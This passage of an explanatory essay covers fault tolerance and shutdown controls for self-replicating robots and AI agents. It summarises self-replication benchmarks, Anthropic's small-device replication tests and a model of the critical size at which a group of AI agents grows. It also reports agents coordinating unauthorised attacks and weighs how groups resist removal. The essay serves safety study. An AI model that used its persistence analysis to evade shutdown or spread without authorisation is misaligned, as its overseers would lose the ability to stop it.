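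If units die one at a time, removing each dead unit from the membership is a safer way to shrink the quorum. In a group of nine, this takes the votes of five working units. A group of eight still needs five votes, but a group of seven needs four. If the group removes each dead unit before the next one fails, it can keep making decisions until only two are left. If five of the nine fail together, the remaining four are too few to remove them, so a common-cause failure can stop the group from making decisions as well as damage its hardware.

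A group that decides by majority quorum is a k-out-of-N system, meaning that it can make decisions as long as at least k of its N units work. In a group of nine, k is five. If each unit independently has a 10% chance of having failed, the chance that at least five still work is 99.9%.

The existing quorum must also approve each new robot before it can vote. Otherwise, the four robots cut off from the other five would need to build only one more to reach a quorum, and both groups could then act.

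### False reports and the one-third limit

The quorum of five works only if each unit either sends correct data or sends nothing. A unit with a damaged sensor or corrupted software may send false data, or even send different data to different parts of the group. If the only unit shared by two quorums does this, the group can approve two conflicting plans.

Let f be the number of units that may behave this way, out of N, and let q be the quorum. The quorum has to satisfy two conditions:

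- q ≤ N − f, so that the faulty units cannot block every decision by staying silent.
- 2q − N > f, so that any two quorums share at least one honest unit.

A group of N units can tolerate f faulty ones only if N is greater than 3f, so fewer than a third of the units can be faulty. With nine units and a quorum of six, the group can tolerate two faulty units, since any two quorums share at least three units. It cannot tolerate three, because the three shared units might be the faulty ones. A group of ten with a quorum of seven can tolerate three, because any two quorums share at least four units.

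Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Swarm Oracle*, tested a related rule with 12 small wheeled robots. The arena contained three panels, and the robots had to agree on the colour of the one marked as valuable. The robots recorded their reports in a blockchain, a shared ledger that each robot keeps a copy of. Each robot started with the same number of reputation tokens, which determined the weight of its vote. The robots reached a decision once reports backed by two-thirds of the voting weight had arrived and a majority of that weight agreed.

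If every robot holds the same number of tokens, a two-thirds quorum is eight of the twelve robots. Four silent robots could block every decision if the quorum were nine, and four lying robots could outvote three honest ones if it were seven. In a quorum of eight, four liars can at best tie with four honest robots.

A group of 12 robots can therefore tolerate at most four faulty ones, or three under the stricter rule that fewer than a third may be faulty. With four attackers in the group, one mistake by an honest robot can break the tie in their favour, and one honest robot getting stuck can delay the decision if the attackers stay silent.

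Pacheco and colleagues ran 160 trials with one to four attackers among the real robots. The attackers sent false reports, stayed silent, did both, or blocked the other robots' view. The group never agreed on a false answer. One or two attackers increased the time to reach agreement by less than 50%, but three or four increased it sharply.

The four attackers gained control in five of 400 longer simulated trials, ending up with more than 60% of the tokens, but they usually lost influence. After each vote, the robots in the majority shared the minority's deposits and, in most trials, also received some new tokens. Robots that lied lost tokens, and robots that stayed silent ended up with a smaller share of the total. As the attackers lost influence, the average time to reach agreement fell from 6 to 3.7 minutes.

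The system does not distinguish damaged robots from malicious ones, so a robot that sends no reports because its wheels are broken loses influence just as one that stays silent on purpose does. But the real-robot trials provide little evidence about permanent hardware loss, because the experimenters stopped a trial to repair any robot with a lasting fault. Pacheco and colleagues also describe physical interference as an open problem, since three or four attackers could form a wall in front of the valuable panel and voting alone could not remove them.

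By the same proportion, 48 robots could tolerate 16 faulty ones, though the experiments did not include a swarm that large. If each robot independently has a 10% chance of being faulty, the chance that more than a third are faulty is about 0.4% for 12 robots and two in a million for 48. A software flaw shared by all the robots would remove this advantage. Larger swarms also need more robots to take part in each decision, which is difficult if they work far apart, so Pacheco and colleagues suggest having smaller committees decide.

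Replication could push a group past the one-third limit. If three of 12 units are faulty and each builds one copy with the same fault, six of 15 units, or 40%, are then faulty. Tokens already prevent a participant from gaining votes by inventing extra identities. Similarly, if every new unit had to take its voting weight from the unit that built it, faulty units could not gain influence by copying themselves.

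### Keeping the group's knowledge

Survivors also need the group's maps, past decisions and building instructions. The simplest protection is to give every unit a full copy. The robots in Swarm Oracle each keep a full copy of their ledger, but updates take time to spread because robots exchange data only when they are within about 15 centimetres of each other. An update took 5.5 seconds on average to reach another robot, and over 90% arrived within 10 seconds. The robots therefore added a new block of reports only about every 10 seconds, which led to fewer conflicting versions of the ledger.

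In the self-organising nervous system, a new brain can take over because every robot carries the target structure from the start. A robot that loses its connection to the robot above it returns to these original settings, so it may lose instructions it received later.

Coded fragments need less storage than full copies. They work like points on a line. If the line represents the data, a group can store many points in different places and recover the line from any two. More complicated curves work the same way with three or more points.

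Suppose nine units have to preserve a 6-gigabyte file, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing before the group can make repairs:

| Method | Total storage | Chance of losing the file |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies on three units | 18 GB | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nine fragments of 2 GB, any three of which are enough | 18 GB | 3 in 1 million |
| Full copies on all nine units | 54 GB | 1 in 1 billion |

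Fragments are over 300 times safer than three full copies that take up the same storage. But if only two units survive, they can't recover the data from their fragments, while a single full copy would be enough. It therefore makes sense for every unit to carry the full building instructions and for the group to store bulky survey data as fragments.

Repairing fragments also takes more traffic than replacing full copies. With full copies on three of the nine units, one loss in three destroys a copy, and replacing it means sending 6 GB, an average of 2 GB per lost unit. With a simple code, every loss destroys a fragment, and rebuilding it means collecting three others, or 6 GB. More elaborate codes can reduce this traffic.

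Newly built units add to the traffic on the group's shared link. If each needs its own 6 GB of instructions, doubling the group from 9 to 18 units means sending 54 GB, which would take five days at one megabit per second. After a disaster, the same link would also have to carry repairs to stored data and the messages that surviving units use to coordinate. New units could start work sooner if the group first sent the instructions for their immediate jobs, but they could not copy themselves until the rest arrived.

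## AI agents that copy themselves between computers

An AI agent that spreads between computers reproduces mostly by copying its files. Unlike a robot, it doesn't need ore mined or processors made for each new unit, because the hardware already exists. Files copy exactly, so these agents avoid the gradual loss of function that Kowald expected in space probes. But the computers usually belong to other people, who can switch them off.

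### What counts as a unit and as a loss

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) define a unit as an active AI system that can help add more units. A hijacked computer with no agent running on it does not count. A controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system. New units don't have to be copies, since a group also grows when it recruits an AI system that was already running.

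A group loses a unit when someone switches off the device, resets it or removes the agent from it, or when the agent runs out of computing budget. The hardware usually survives, and a wiped device is like an empty patch in Levins's model because the agent can return unless the owner has made the device more secure.

One unit can also occupy several machines, which makes it fragile. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic split a model across 15 Android TV boxes because no single box had enough memory to hold it, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026). If each box had a 1% chance per day of being unplugged, a unit on one box would last 100 days on average. A unit that needed all 15 would have a 14% chance of stopping each day and would last about a week on average, unless other boxes held spare copies of its pieces.

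Smaller models fit on one device but are less capable. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a model with one billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on a cheap home computer and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates a choice that designers of robot groups also face, between a few capable units and many simple ones.

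### What the tests have measured

An early benchmark, RepliBench (2025), divided replication into four areas: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) out of its developer's systems, setting the model up on new hardware, and persisting there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 families of tasks, according to a summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). That is a lenient standard, since a model that succeeded in 7% of single tries would meet it. RepliBench tested the skills separately, so it did not show whether a model could complete the whole process.

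In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported tests of the whole process. An AI model released in May 2025 produced a working copy of a freely available model in 6% of attempts, while a model released in February 2026 did so in 81%.

Those tests used powerful processors, but Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied cheap devices in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. In Anthropic's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. According to Saxton, the model on the 15 TV boxes had 26 billion parameters and produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second. At that speed, a thousand tokens take about 43 minutes.

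Anthropic also tested a simplified version of the full cycle on eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model that anyone can download, reached all eight in four of five trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. The researchers had removed some of the security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Saxton notes that they called the results an upper bound and said they did not yet have "a full rogue replicator".

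Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Small error rates add up over a long task, so a model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes all ten only 35% of the time. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on the simplified cycle by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

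Copies can also benefit from earlier copies' experience. In one of Anthropic's tests, small models left notes for their successors. According to Nolan, the first generation completed the set-up task 45% of the time, and the best later generation completed it 84% of the time. This is the opposite of the decline in Kowald's probes, but mistaken notes could spread the same way as useful ones.

Zhou and Freeman expect such a group to take days to double in number. If it doubled every three days without losses, its replication rate would be 0.23 per day, about 700 times that of the robots in the earlier examples, which each made 0.12 copies a year. But its loss rate could also be high. If every unit needed 15 boxes with the risks described above, the loss rate would be about 0.15 per day, and the group would take nearly nine days to double. It would shrink if the loss rate exceeded 0.23 per day.

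### Older worms and the case for calm

Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less new than it seems. Worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without human help, have infected cheap devices for years. Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) gives the example of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices. Another such network, Kimwolf, infected more than two million devices, most of them off-brand TV boxes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. A group can therefore spread across millions of machines without AI.

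Zhou and Freeman reply that an AI agent could work out how to run on unfamiliar devices. If so, the main difference for survival would be how vulnerable the agent is to common-cause failures. An ordinary worm relies on weaknesses its author knew about, so fixing them can stop every copy. An agent that adapts to each device would be harder to stop this way, but all its copies would still share the same model's flaws.

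AI agents would also have disadvantages that ordinary worms don't. They are much larger, and experts cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would look suspicious. The experts consider human attackers a more immediate worry. Small models produce less traffic but have little computing power to work with. Stanciuc reports that a network as large as Kimwolf would have only about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips.

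Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, as saying that Anthropic's test was "engineered to succeed", because the researchers' own software started the agents, told them to spread and gave them easy targets. His objection is a good reason not to treat four successes in five trials as a forecast for real networks. It matters less for the finding that a small model could get a model running on most of the hardware, because that finding did not depend on how easily an agent could spread.

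### When independent agents multiply

A group of agents may shrink even if they can copy themselves. Crawley and Tanaka's model compares the number of units a group adds with the number it loses in the average time an attempt to add units takes.

In the first version, each of the N units makes its own attempt, which succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ units on average, and the group loses a fraction μ of its existing units per interval. The expected change in each interval is therefore

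κqN − μN

and the group grows only if

q > μ/κ

Suppose the group loses 10% of its units per interval and a success adds 0.5 units on average. For the group to grow, the success probability has to exceed 0.1/0.5, or 0.20. If it is 0.10, the group shrinks by an average of 5% per interval. As in the birth-death process, the average growth per unit does not depend on the group's size.

### How cooperation creates a critical size

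In the second version, all the units work together on one attempt. It succeeds with a probability p(N) that depends on the size of the group, and a success adds κN units. The expected change per interval becomes

N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

Cooperation among agents already has some precedent. Crawley and Tanaka cite a 2026 incident in which agents at OpenAI created a message board and used it to share discoveries and coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems.

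The model derives p(N) by treating each attempt as a search through many possible sequences of actions:

1. Each action leads to about B further options, so searching one step deeper takes about B times as much work.
2. The depth that a group can search therefore grows with the logarithm of the work it does.
3. Each additional step of depth solves the same share of the cases that were still failing.
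4. The units divide the search efficiently and share what they find, so the group's useful work is proportional to N.

Together, these assumptions give

1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref) × (N / N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success probability that testers measured in a group of N_ref units. The exponent β, the collaboration gain, determines how quickly the chance of failure falls as the group grows. Each doubling multiplies that chance by 2^(−β).

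If a small group succeeds too rarely to replace its losses, a larger one may still succeed often enough. The critical population size is the number of units at which additions equal losses. Writing p_crit for μ/κ, it is

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref) / (1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents have a success probability of 0.10, the threshold is 0.20 and the collaboration gain is 0.035. The chance of failure has to fall from 0.90 to 0.80, but each doubling of the group reduces it by only 2.4%. That takes almost five doublings:

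N_crit = 16 × (0.90 / 0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

With the same losses and additions as before (μ = 0.1 and κ = 0.5), the model gives:

| Units | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected change per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.10 | −5.0% |
| 100 | 0.16 | −2.2% |
| 463 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | +1.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | +4.1% |

Testers who studied only 16 agents would see the group shrink and might conclude that the agents were safe. A thousand of the same agents would multiply, though slowly at first, taking about 47 intervals at these rates to reach 2,000.

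In 1932, Allee and Bowen reported that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish on its own. Ecologists call this benefit of company an Allee effect. The effect is weak if company only helps a population grow faster, and strong if the population shrinks when it is below a certain size and grows when it is above it. A group below that size shrinks on average, so it can die out without bad luck.

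### How firm is the figure of 463?

Crawley and Tanaka offer their model as a way to think about the problem, not as a precise prediction, and the example is hypothetical. Even if the model is right, the critical size depends heavily on the collaboration gain, for which there is little evidence.

They compared their formula with results that OpenAI published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a test of finding ways to exploit known software flaws, the estimated gain ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the critical size would be about 1,780 at the lower end and 88 at the upper end. Each estimate rests on three data points, and many other curves would fit them equally well. The test also didn't measure whether agents could add units to a group.

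The assumption that useful work keeps pace with the number of units matters too. Crawley and Tanaka tried three alternatives:

| How the group's useful work grows | Sizes at which the group grows |
|---|---|
| In proportion to N | Above 463 |
| In proportion to N^0.72, because of duplicated effort | Above 1,714 |
| Levels off, with 63% of the maximum reached at 1,500 units | Above 550 |
| Peaks at 1,500 units, then falls because of congestion | Between 761 and 2,610 |

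In the last case, a group that passed 761 members would grow to about 2,610 and stay there, since a larger group would shrink back. If work levels off, groups of any size would shrink if the collaboration gain were below about 0.026.

The formula also describes only the average outcome, and luck matters more in a joint attempt because the units all succeed or all fail. With μ = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, suppose a success makes the group 40% larger after losses and a failure makes it 10% smaller. A group of 1,000 units grows on average, but a typical run of successes and failures shrinks it, for the same reason that severe swings did in Lande's model. The group would need about 1,900 units to grow in a typical run. The average and typical outcomes would differ less if each interval brought smaller gains and losses.

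### Constant losses

Crawley and Tanaka assume that a group loses the same fraction of its units in every interval, regardless of its size. This fraction has a large effect on the critical size:

| Losses compared with the example | Success probability needed | Critical size |
|---|---|---|
| 25% lower | 0.15 | 82 |
| Same | 0.20 | 463 |
| 25% higher | 0.25 | 2,900 |
| 50% higher | 0.30 | 21,000 |
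| Twice as high | 0.40 | 1.7 million |

Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that a larger group might be easier to notice. If each doubling in size raised the fraction lost by just 7%, the group in the example would shrink at every size. Replication could also increase losses. Stanciuc reports that a spreading model would send large files between devices that don't normally communicate, which internet providers could detect. But a larger group might lose a smaller fraction of its units if they warned one another of danger.

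Losses may also come all at once. Suppose a software update removes the agents from 60% of devices. A group of 1,000 would fall to 400, which is below the critical size, and would keep shrinking even if losses returned to normal. If the agents did not cooperate, the 400 survivors would grow at the same rate per agent as the original 1,000.

Conditions that change over time can also help a group. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) gives an example of two sets of conditions that would each drive a population to extinction, but that allow more agents in total when they alternate. In a simpler, invented case, each agent lasts one week. In odd weeks, an agent on a rented server leaves two copies on home devices, while agents on home devices leave none. In even weeks, an agent on a home device leaves two copies on servers, while agents on servers leave none. If either week's rule applied every week,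 the group would soon die out. If the rules alternate, one server agent in an odd week leads to two agents the next week, then four, then eight.

### Unlimited resources

The model also assumes that computers, login credentials and other resources never become scarce. This is reasonable for a small group but not for one that keeps growing. Once the group has taken the easiest machines, each success should add fewer units per member, so κ would fall and the critical success probability μ/κ would rise. Growth would stop when μ/κ reached p(N). Like any group with a maximum size, the group would then be certain to die out eventually, though this might take a very long time.

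There are enough cheap devices for a group the size of the one in the example. If each unit needed 15 TV boxes, 463 units would need about 7,000, a tiny fraction of the two million devices in Kimwolf. It is less clear whether agents running at less than half a token per second could do enough useful work to benefit from cooperation. Collaboration gains measured on fast processors might not apply to them.

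Another assumption is that each success adds units in proportion to the group's size. This would make sense if one discovery let every unit add others at the same time. But a stolen account with a fixed budget might pay for 50 new units whether the group had 20 members or 2,000. With the other numbers from the example, a group that gained 50 units per success would have no critical size to pass, and would grow from 16 to about 73 and then level off.

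### Population pacing

Crawley and Tanaka recommend population pacing, which means adding agents gradually under controlled conditions and measuring how their abilities change. Developers would estimate the critical size and keep their deployments below it. They would also do "ecological red teaming", which tests whether a group of agents could expand, not only what a fixed number of them can do.

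Each new generation of models would need new tests. If 16 agents in the example had a success probability of 0.15 instead of 0.10, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 90. At 0.20 or above, even the group of 16 could sustain itself.

OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but Crawley and Tanaka note that its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents. Testing larger groups would reduce the need to extrapolate, but it would be expensive. Pacing would also cover only the agents that developers deploy themselves, not copies of freely available models that other people run.

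### Making copies and lasting

None of these tests shows whether a group of agents can maintain its numbers while continually losing units. RepliBench included persistence, but it scored separate tasks rather than the survival of a group. Air and colleagues ended a chain of copies after three steps, while the last copy was still working. In Anthropic's test, the agents spread to eight devices in four of five trials, but this result doesn't measure how long they would last if people kept cleaning the devices.

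Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype by researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions as "a persistent, self-sufficient virus". It runs its AI model on the processors of the computers it infects, so it does not need its own hardware. This removes one reason a group of copies might die out, but it does not show what rate of loss the group could survive.

ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic recommends both making systems harder to infect and preparing for replicators that are "here to stay". A group of such replicators would have no central point where someone could shut it down, so removing every copy would probably be difficult. The group could still die out if it lost units faster than it added them.

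To test persistence directly, researchers could start a group on isolated computers and wipe a fixed share of the computers every hour. They could then raise that share until the group shrank to find the highest loss rate it can survive. Repeating the test with 16, 64 and 256 units would show whether larger groups can withstand heavier losses, as Crawley and Tanaka's model predicts.

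## How people limit or stop a replicating group

A group that replaces lost units will do so whether a storm destroyed them or someone switched them off. Spare units, distant sites and fast replication help it recover from either kind of loss, so they can also make it hard to stop.

The birth-death model shows how hard. If people remove a fraction h of the units each year on top of the ordinary loss rate d, the group shrinks on average only if

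b < d + h

For a group of robots with a yearly build rate of b = 0.12 and a yearly loss rate of d = 0.10, removing a little over 2% of the robots a year is enough to make the group shrink. For AI agents that double every three days and have no other losses, people would have to remove about a fifth of them every day to keep the number steady.

A single large sweep also works better against slow replicators. If people removed 95 of 100 such robots, the remaining five would have a 40% chance of dying out, and at the average growth rate they would take 150 years to grow back to 100. A group of AI agents reduced by the same share would recover in 13 days.

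### Separate hardware, shared dependence

Those figures assume that people have to find and remove the units themselves, but often they could instead cut off something that every unit needs to replicate. Suppose 100 robots work at ten sites that share no natural hazard, but every new robot needs a processor from one factory on Earth. Closing the factory ends replication at all ten sites once their stocks run out. Shutting down a command channel can have the same effect if all the robots depend on it. If robots build only on instructions with a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, the key holder can also stop replication by withholding signed instructions.

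A reliable way to stop a group is therefore to trigger a common-cause failure by withholding something that all the units depend on. If accidents rarely interrupt this shared dependence, the group can be robust to breakdowns but not to shutdown. An accident that does interrupt it can still end the group, however many units it has.

Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that the ability to self-replicate is a poor way to judge the risk of runaway growth. What a machine needs from outside is at least as important.

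### Who decides to build another robot

Where people can intervene also depends on which machines make the decisions. In *Concepts for 3D Printing-Based Self-Replicating Robot Command and Coordination Techniques*, Jones and Straub propose a decision procedure for each robot in a replicating group. The robot can explore, gather resources, repair another robot, build a new one, do other mission work or stay idle. The decision to build depends on four factors:

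- the materials the group has collected, located or expects to find
- whether the building equipment can make the design
- whether the mission needs another robot
- whether the group has room for one

The designer decides whether one robot assigns all the tasks or each robot makes its own decisions, and whether a hub does all the building or every robot can replicate. The procedure works with any combination of these choices.

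When a group relies on one central builder, or hub, people can end replication by switching the hub off, though the workers keep running. The hub is a single point of failure at least until the group has built a second one. Jones and Straub expect such a group to have less reason to distribute its decision-making, since it already depends on the hub.

The opposite combination looks more useful for a group meant to be durable but easy to stop. Every robot could carry building equipment, but none could build without approval from a central authority. The group could then rebuild after losing most of its robots, as long as the authority still approved.

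The procedure's four factors do not include a person's consent. People control the group mainly in advance, by setting the objectives and perhaps a maximum number of robots. Jones and Straub assessed the procedure for nine possible uses by reasoning about each, without simulations or trials. They rated security as very low for military robots and left the ethical and social consequences of replication to later work.

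### Parts from outside

The simplest limit is a gap in closure, which is a part that the group cannot make or replace with something else and that people supply from a source they control. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, mentions kill switches that cut off a group's centralised supplies, but considers them unsuitable for an interstellar probe, which would be far from any central supply.

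The drawback is that a failed delivery looks the same as a deliberate cut-off. A stock of parts protects the group against failed deliveries, but it also delays the effect of a deliberate cut-off. If six robots with a loss rate of 0.10 keep enough processors for three replacements, they have a 97% chance of not running short during a two-year break in deliveries. After a deliberate cut-off, the same stock would last five years on average.

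Cutting off the supply of parts also leaves the existing robots working. Even with no parts in stock, the last of the six would fail only after about 25 years on average. Cutting off parts therefore controls growth well but is far too slow for an emergency.

### A signal for each replication

Units can also wait for an outside signal before building a copy, even when they have every part they need. This requires a working channel, a way to verify the sender, and people who can judge whether the group should have another unit.

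During a break in communication, the group cannot replace lost units. At a loss rate of 0.10 per year, it would lose 39% of its units in five years without contact. The survivors could resume replication when contact returned, so a short break does the group little harm.

A less obvious drawback is the work of approving replacements. A thousand robots with that loss rate need about two replacements a week to keep their numbers steady, but a thousand AI agents with a loss rate of 0.15 per day need 150 a day. At that pace, people would probably start approving replacements in bulk, and a bulk approval for 1,000 units would let the group add that many before anyone checks again.

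### Counters that cap generations

Ellery proposes a limit that requires no contact with people and is modeled on the Hayflick limit in living cells. Each time most human cells divide, their telomeres, the protective caps on the ends of chromosomes, get shorter, and after about 50 divisions the cells stop dividing.

In Ellery's design, a machine stores its instructions in magnetic core memory, an old technology that tolerates radiation well. The instructions have a tail of blank memory cells attached. To replicate, the machine removes one cell from its own tail, builds a blank memory with a tail of the same reduced length, and copies the instructions into it. A machine with no tail left cannot replicate. Ellery prefers removing hardware to lowering a software counter because removing hardware is more robust.

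If every machine, old or new, makes r copies in each round, one founder gives rise to

(1 + r)^i

machines after i rounds. With two copies each, 13 rounds produce about 1.6 million machines. With one copy each, it takes between 20 and 21 rounds to reach a similar number. For exploring the Galaxy, Ellery suggests 24 rounds of two copies and gives a total of 424 billion machines, but the formula gives 282 billion. The higher figure is what results from adding up the totals after every round, which counts the same machines repeatedly.

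A machine that makes two copies per round needs a second counter, and Ellery warns that a fault in this counter could cause uncontrolled replication, much as cancer cells escape the limit on cell division. As a last safeguard, Ellery suggests a stored program that runs if a machine starts a third copy in one round. The program would overwrite the machine's neural networks so that they could only output their own settings, leaving the machine unable to replicate.

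A counter that works perfectly guarantees that the group will die out. Each machine that fails takes with it all the descendants its remaining tail allowed. With 13 rounds of two copies and a loss rate of 0.10 per year, the average number of machines after t years can be at most

1.6 million × e^(−0.1t)

whether the group uses its rounds quickly or saves them for replacing losses. It has less than a 0.4% chance of lasting 200 years. People could extend its life by sending new machines with full tails, but the group would then depend on deliveries again.

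### Permission that expires

The computer scientists Roy Sterritt and Mike Hinchey proposed that software agents and robots should shut themselves down unless they keep receiving a signal to stay alive, a design called death by default. An ordinary kill switch works only if the command gets through, so it can't stop a unit whose receiver is broken. Under death by default, a broken receiver causes the unit to shut down.

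Their model was apoptosis, the orderly self-destruction of cells. Ellery gives the example of epithelial cells, which line organs and other surfaces. These cells destroy themselves when they detach from the cells beneath them, and cancers can result when something suppresses this process.

A rule that shuts units down permanently when they go too long without a renewal is the only one of these limits that stops existing units as well as new ones. It can also destroy a group that is working properly. Suppose twelve robots on the far side of the Moon shut down after 30 days without a renewal, and a relay satellite passes on a new renewal every day. If the satellite fails and its replacement takes 45 days to arrive, all twelve robots will shut down on day 30.

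At a loss rate of 0.10 per year, the group had an 86% chance of losing no robots to hardware faults in those 45 days. More robots would not have saved the group, because they would all have had the same deadline, and more sites would not have helped if they used the same relay.

A longer renewal period makes such accidents rarer but gives a group more time to grow after people decide to stop it. Suppose the link fails once every two years on average and the chance that an interruption lasts more than W days is e^(−W/10), so that the average interruption lasts 10 days. The robots make 0.12 copies a year, the AI agents double every three days, and neither has other losses:

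| Renewal period | Average time until an interruption ends the group | Robots' growth before shutdown | AI agents' growth before shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5 years | 0.3% | 10-fold |
| 30 days | 40 years | 1% | 1,000-fold |
| 90 days | 16,000 years | 3% | a billion-fold |

A 90-day period is an easy choice for the robots, but none of the periods in the table works well for the agents. However, agents on ordinary computer networks would usually face much shorter interruptions. If interruptions averaged an hour and were just as rare, a nine-hour period would be as safe as 90 days in the table, and the agents could grow by only 9%.

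A less drastic design suspends units when the signal stops and restarts them when it returns. Suspension does little harm to software, but a robot that suspends itself before the lunar night may freeze unless its heaters keep running. A second, independent transmitter would also make accidental shutdowns rarer, but people would then have to turn off both transmitters to stop the group.

### Caps on total numbers

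Jones and Straub give practical reasons for capping the number of robots. A central robot can command only a limited number of others, and energy, spare parts and space may be scarce. A cap could also keep a group of cooperating AI agents below its critical population size, which is the aim of population pacing.

A cap on the number of units requires a reliable count. If communication fails, the units may build too many, as in the example of nine robots that a ridge split into two groups. Requiring a quorum before building would prevent this, but the smaller group could not replace its losses. An expiry rule carries the opposite risk, because a communication failure may shut down too many units.

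If each site has a fixed share of the group's total limit, the sites don't need to keep a common count. Ten sites could each have a limit of ten robots, which would keep the total to 100 even if the sites never communicated. But if a disaster made one site unusable, its share would go unused, and the group would be limited to 90.

A cap's effect on a group's survival depends on how low the cap is. In the examples based on Lande's formulas, independent losses threatened a group capped at 25 units but hardly mattered to one capped at 100. Bad years or shared disasters would usually end the larger group much sooner than independent losses would.

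### What happens when a copy loses its limit

A unit that has lost its replication limit can keep replicating when the others have to stop. If its copies inherit the change, they make up a growing share of the group, even if they are no better at anything else.

Suppose a cap holds a group at a million robots, but one robot and its descendants ignore it. With b = 0.12 and d = 0.10, this line has a one-in-six chance of surviving. If it survives, it would typically take about 600 years to reach a million. A line of AI agents that doubled every three days would take 60 days. A rare failure of the cap could therefore be serious in fast-replicating machines even if it is harmless in slow ones.

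This argument depends on inherited differences, and exact copying prevents new ones from arising. If every machine has the same instructions, including the same limit, selection has no differences to act on. In *To evolve or not to evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben (2019) consider controlling self-replicating machines by preventing them from evolving. Their method stores the instructions redundantly and corrects errors.

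The more copies a group makes, the more exact the copying has to be. If each copy has a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing its limit, the chance that at least one does is less than two in a million among 1.6 million copies, and about 10% among the 100 billion copies that Wiley estimates for exploring the Galaxy. The real chance could be much lower, because most errors would probably ruin a machine, as they did in Hintze's self-copying program, instead of removing only its limit.

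Exact copying does not help if the limit was missing or faulty in the first machine, because every descendant will have the same defect. It also does not prevent manufacturing errors, which could leave a machine with perfect instructions but a broken counter.

This kind of selection is less likely to remove a robot's dependence on outside parts. A single fault might disable a counter that limits copying, but it is unlikely to give a robot the equipment to make processors. If a group will replicate many times, it is therefore safer to build the robots without an ability than to program them not to use it.

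### Whether to build replicating probes at all

The oldest dispute about these risks concerns hypothetical self-replicating space probes. In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any advanced civilisation would use such probes to explore the Galaxy because they would be so economical. Since none have appeared here, he concluded that no other advanced civilisation exists.

In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of readers' letters published in Physics Today in March 1982, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expected self-replicating machines to mutate, because no template can guarantee a faithful copy and cosmic rays would keep altering the machines. He therefore thought that a wise society, if it built them at all, would keep them within a few hundred parsecs of home, or roughly a thousand light years.

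In 1983, Carl Sagan and William Newman calculated that the copies of a single probe, multiplying exponentially, could convert the entire mass of the Galaxy into probes within 2 million years, according to *Cosmological thinking* (2010). *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* reports that this would take 150 generations and produce about 10^47 probes. Sagan and Newman concluded that any species intelligent enough to build such machines would see the danger and refuse to build them. The absence of probes would then not be evidence for or against the existence of other civilisations.

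Tipler had already addressed the danger of mutation in his 1980 paper. According to Wiley, Tipler accepted the danger but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. They could build in restrictions so fundamental that a mutated probe would never function.

The 2-million-year figure depends on how fast the probes replicate, and Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) notes that Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate than Tipler did. A working generation limit would rule out the scenario. But Tipler assumes in his reply that the restrictions work in every copy, and Ellery's faulty counter shows how a safeguard could itself cause runaway growth.

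Wiley thinks the two sides had different machines in mind. Sagan and Newman's fears fit a reckless project by a civilisation slightly ahead of ours, while Tipler's supporters imagine probes at least as intelligent as people. Wiley suggests dismissing any disaster that would be unimaginable for a group of brilliant, wise humans exploring the Galaxy. This test assumes that the probes would be wise as well as clever, but much of the dispute is about whether they would be.

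Sagan and Newman's argument works better as advice than as an explanation for the missing probes, because it explains their absence only if every civilisation refuses to build them. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) cites earlier researchers who call explanations that depend on universal choices the "monocultural fallacy". In Kipping's own model, which starts the count 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, over half the universe would be full of aggressive replicators by now if more than about one galaxy in a million had produced one that spread at a tenth of the speed of light.

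*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes a middle course between universal refusal to replicate and runaway growth. It predicts that advanced AI systems will replicate slowly and in ways that allow auditing, because they would regard uncontrolled copying as a major risk. This prediction concerns the motives of hypothetical machines, so it offers little reassurance about real ones.

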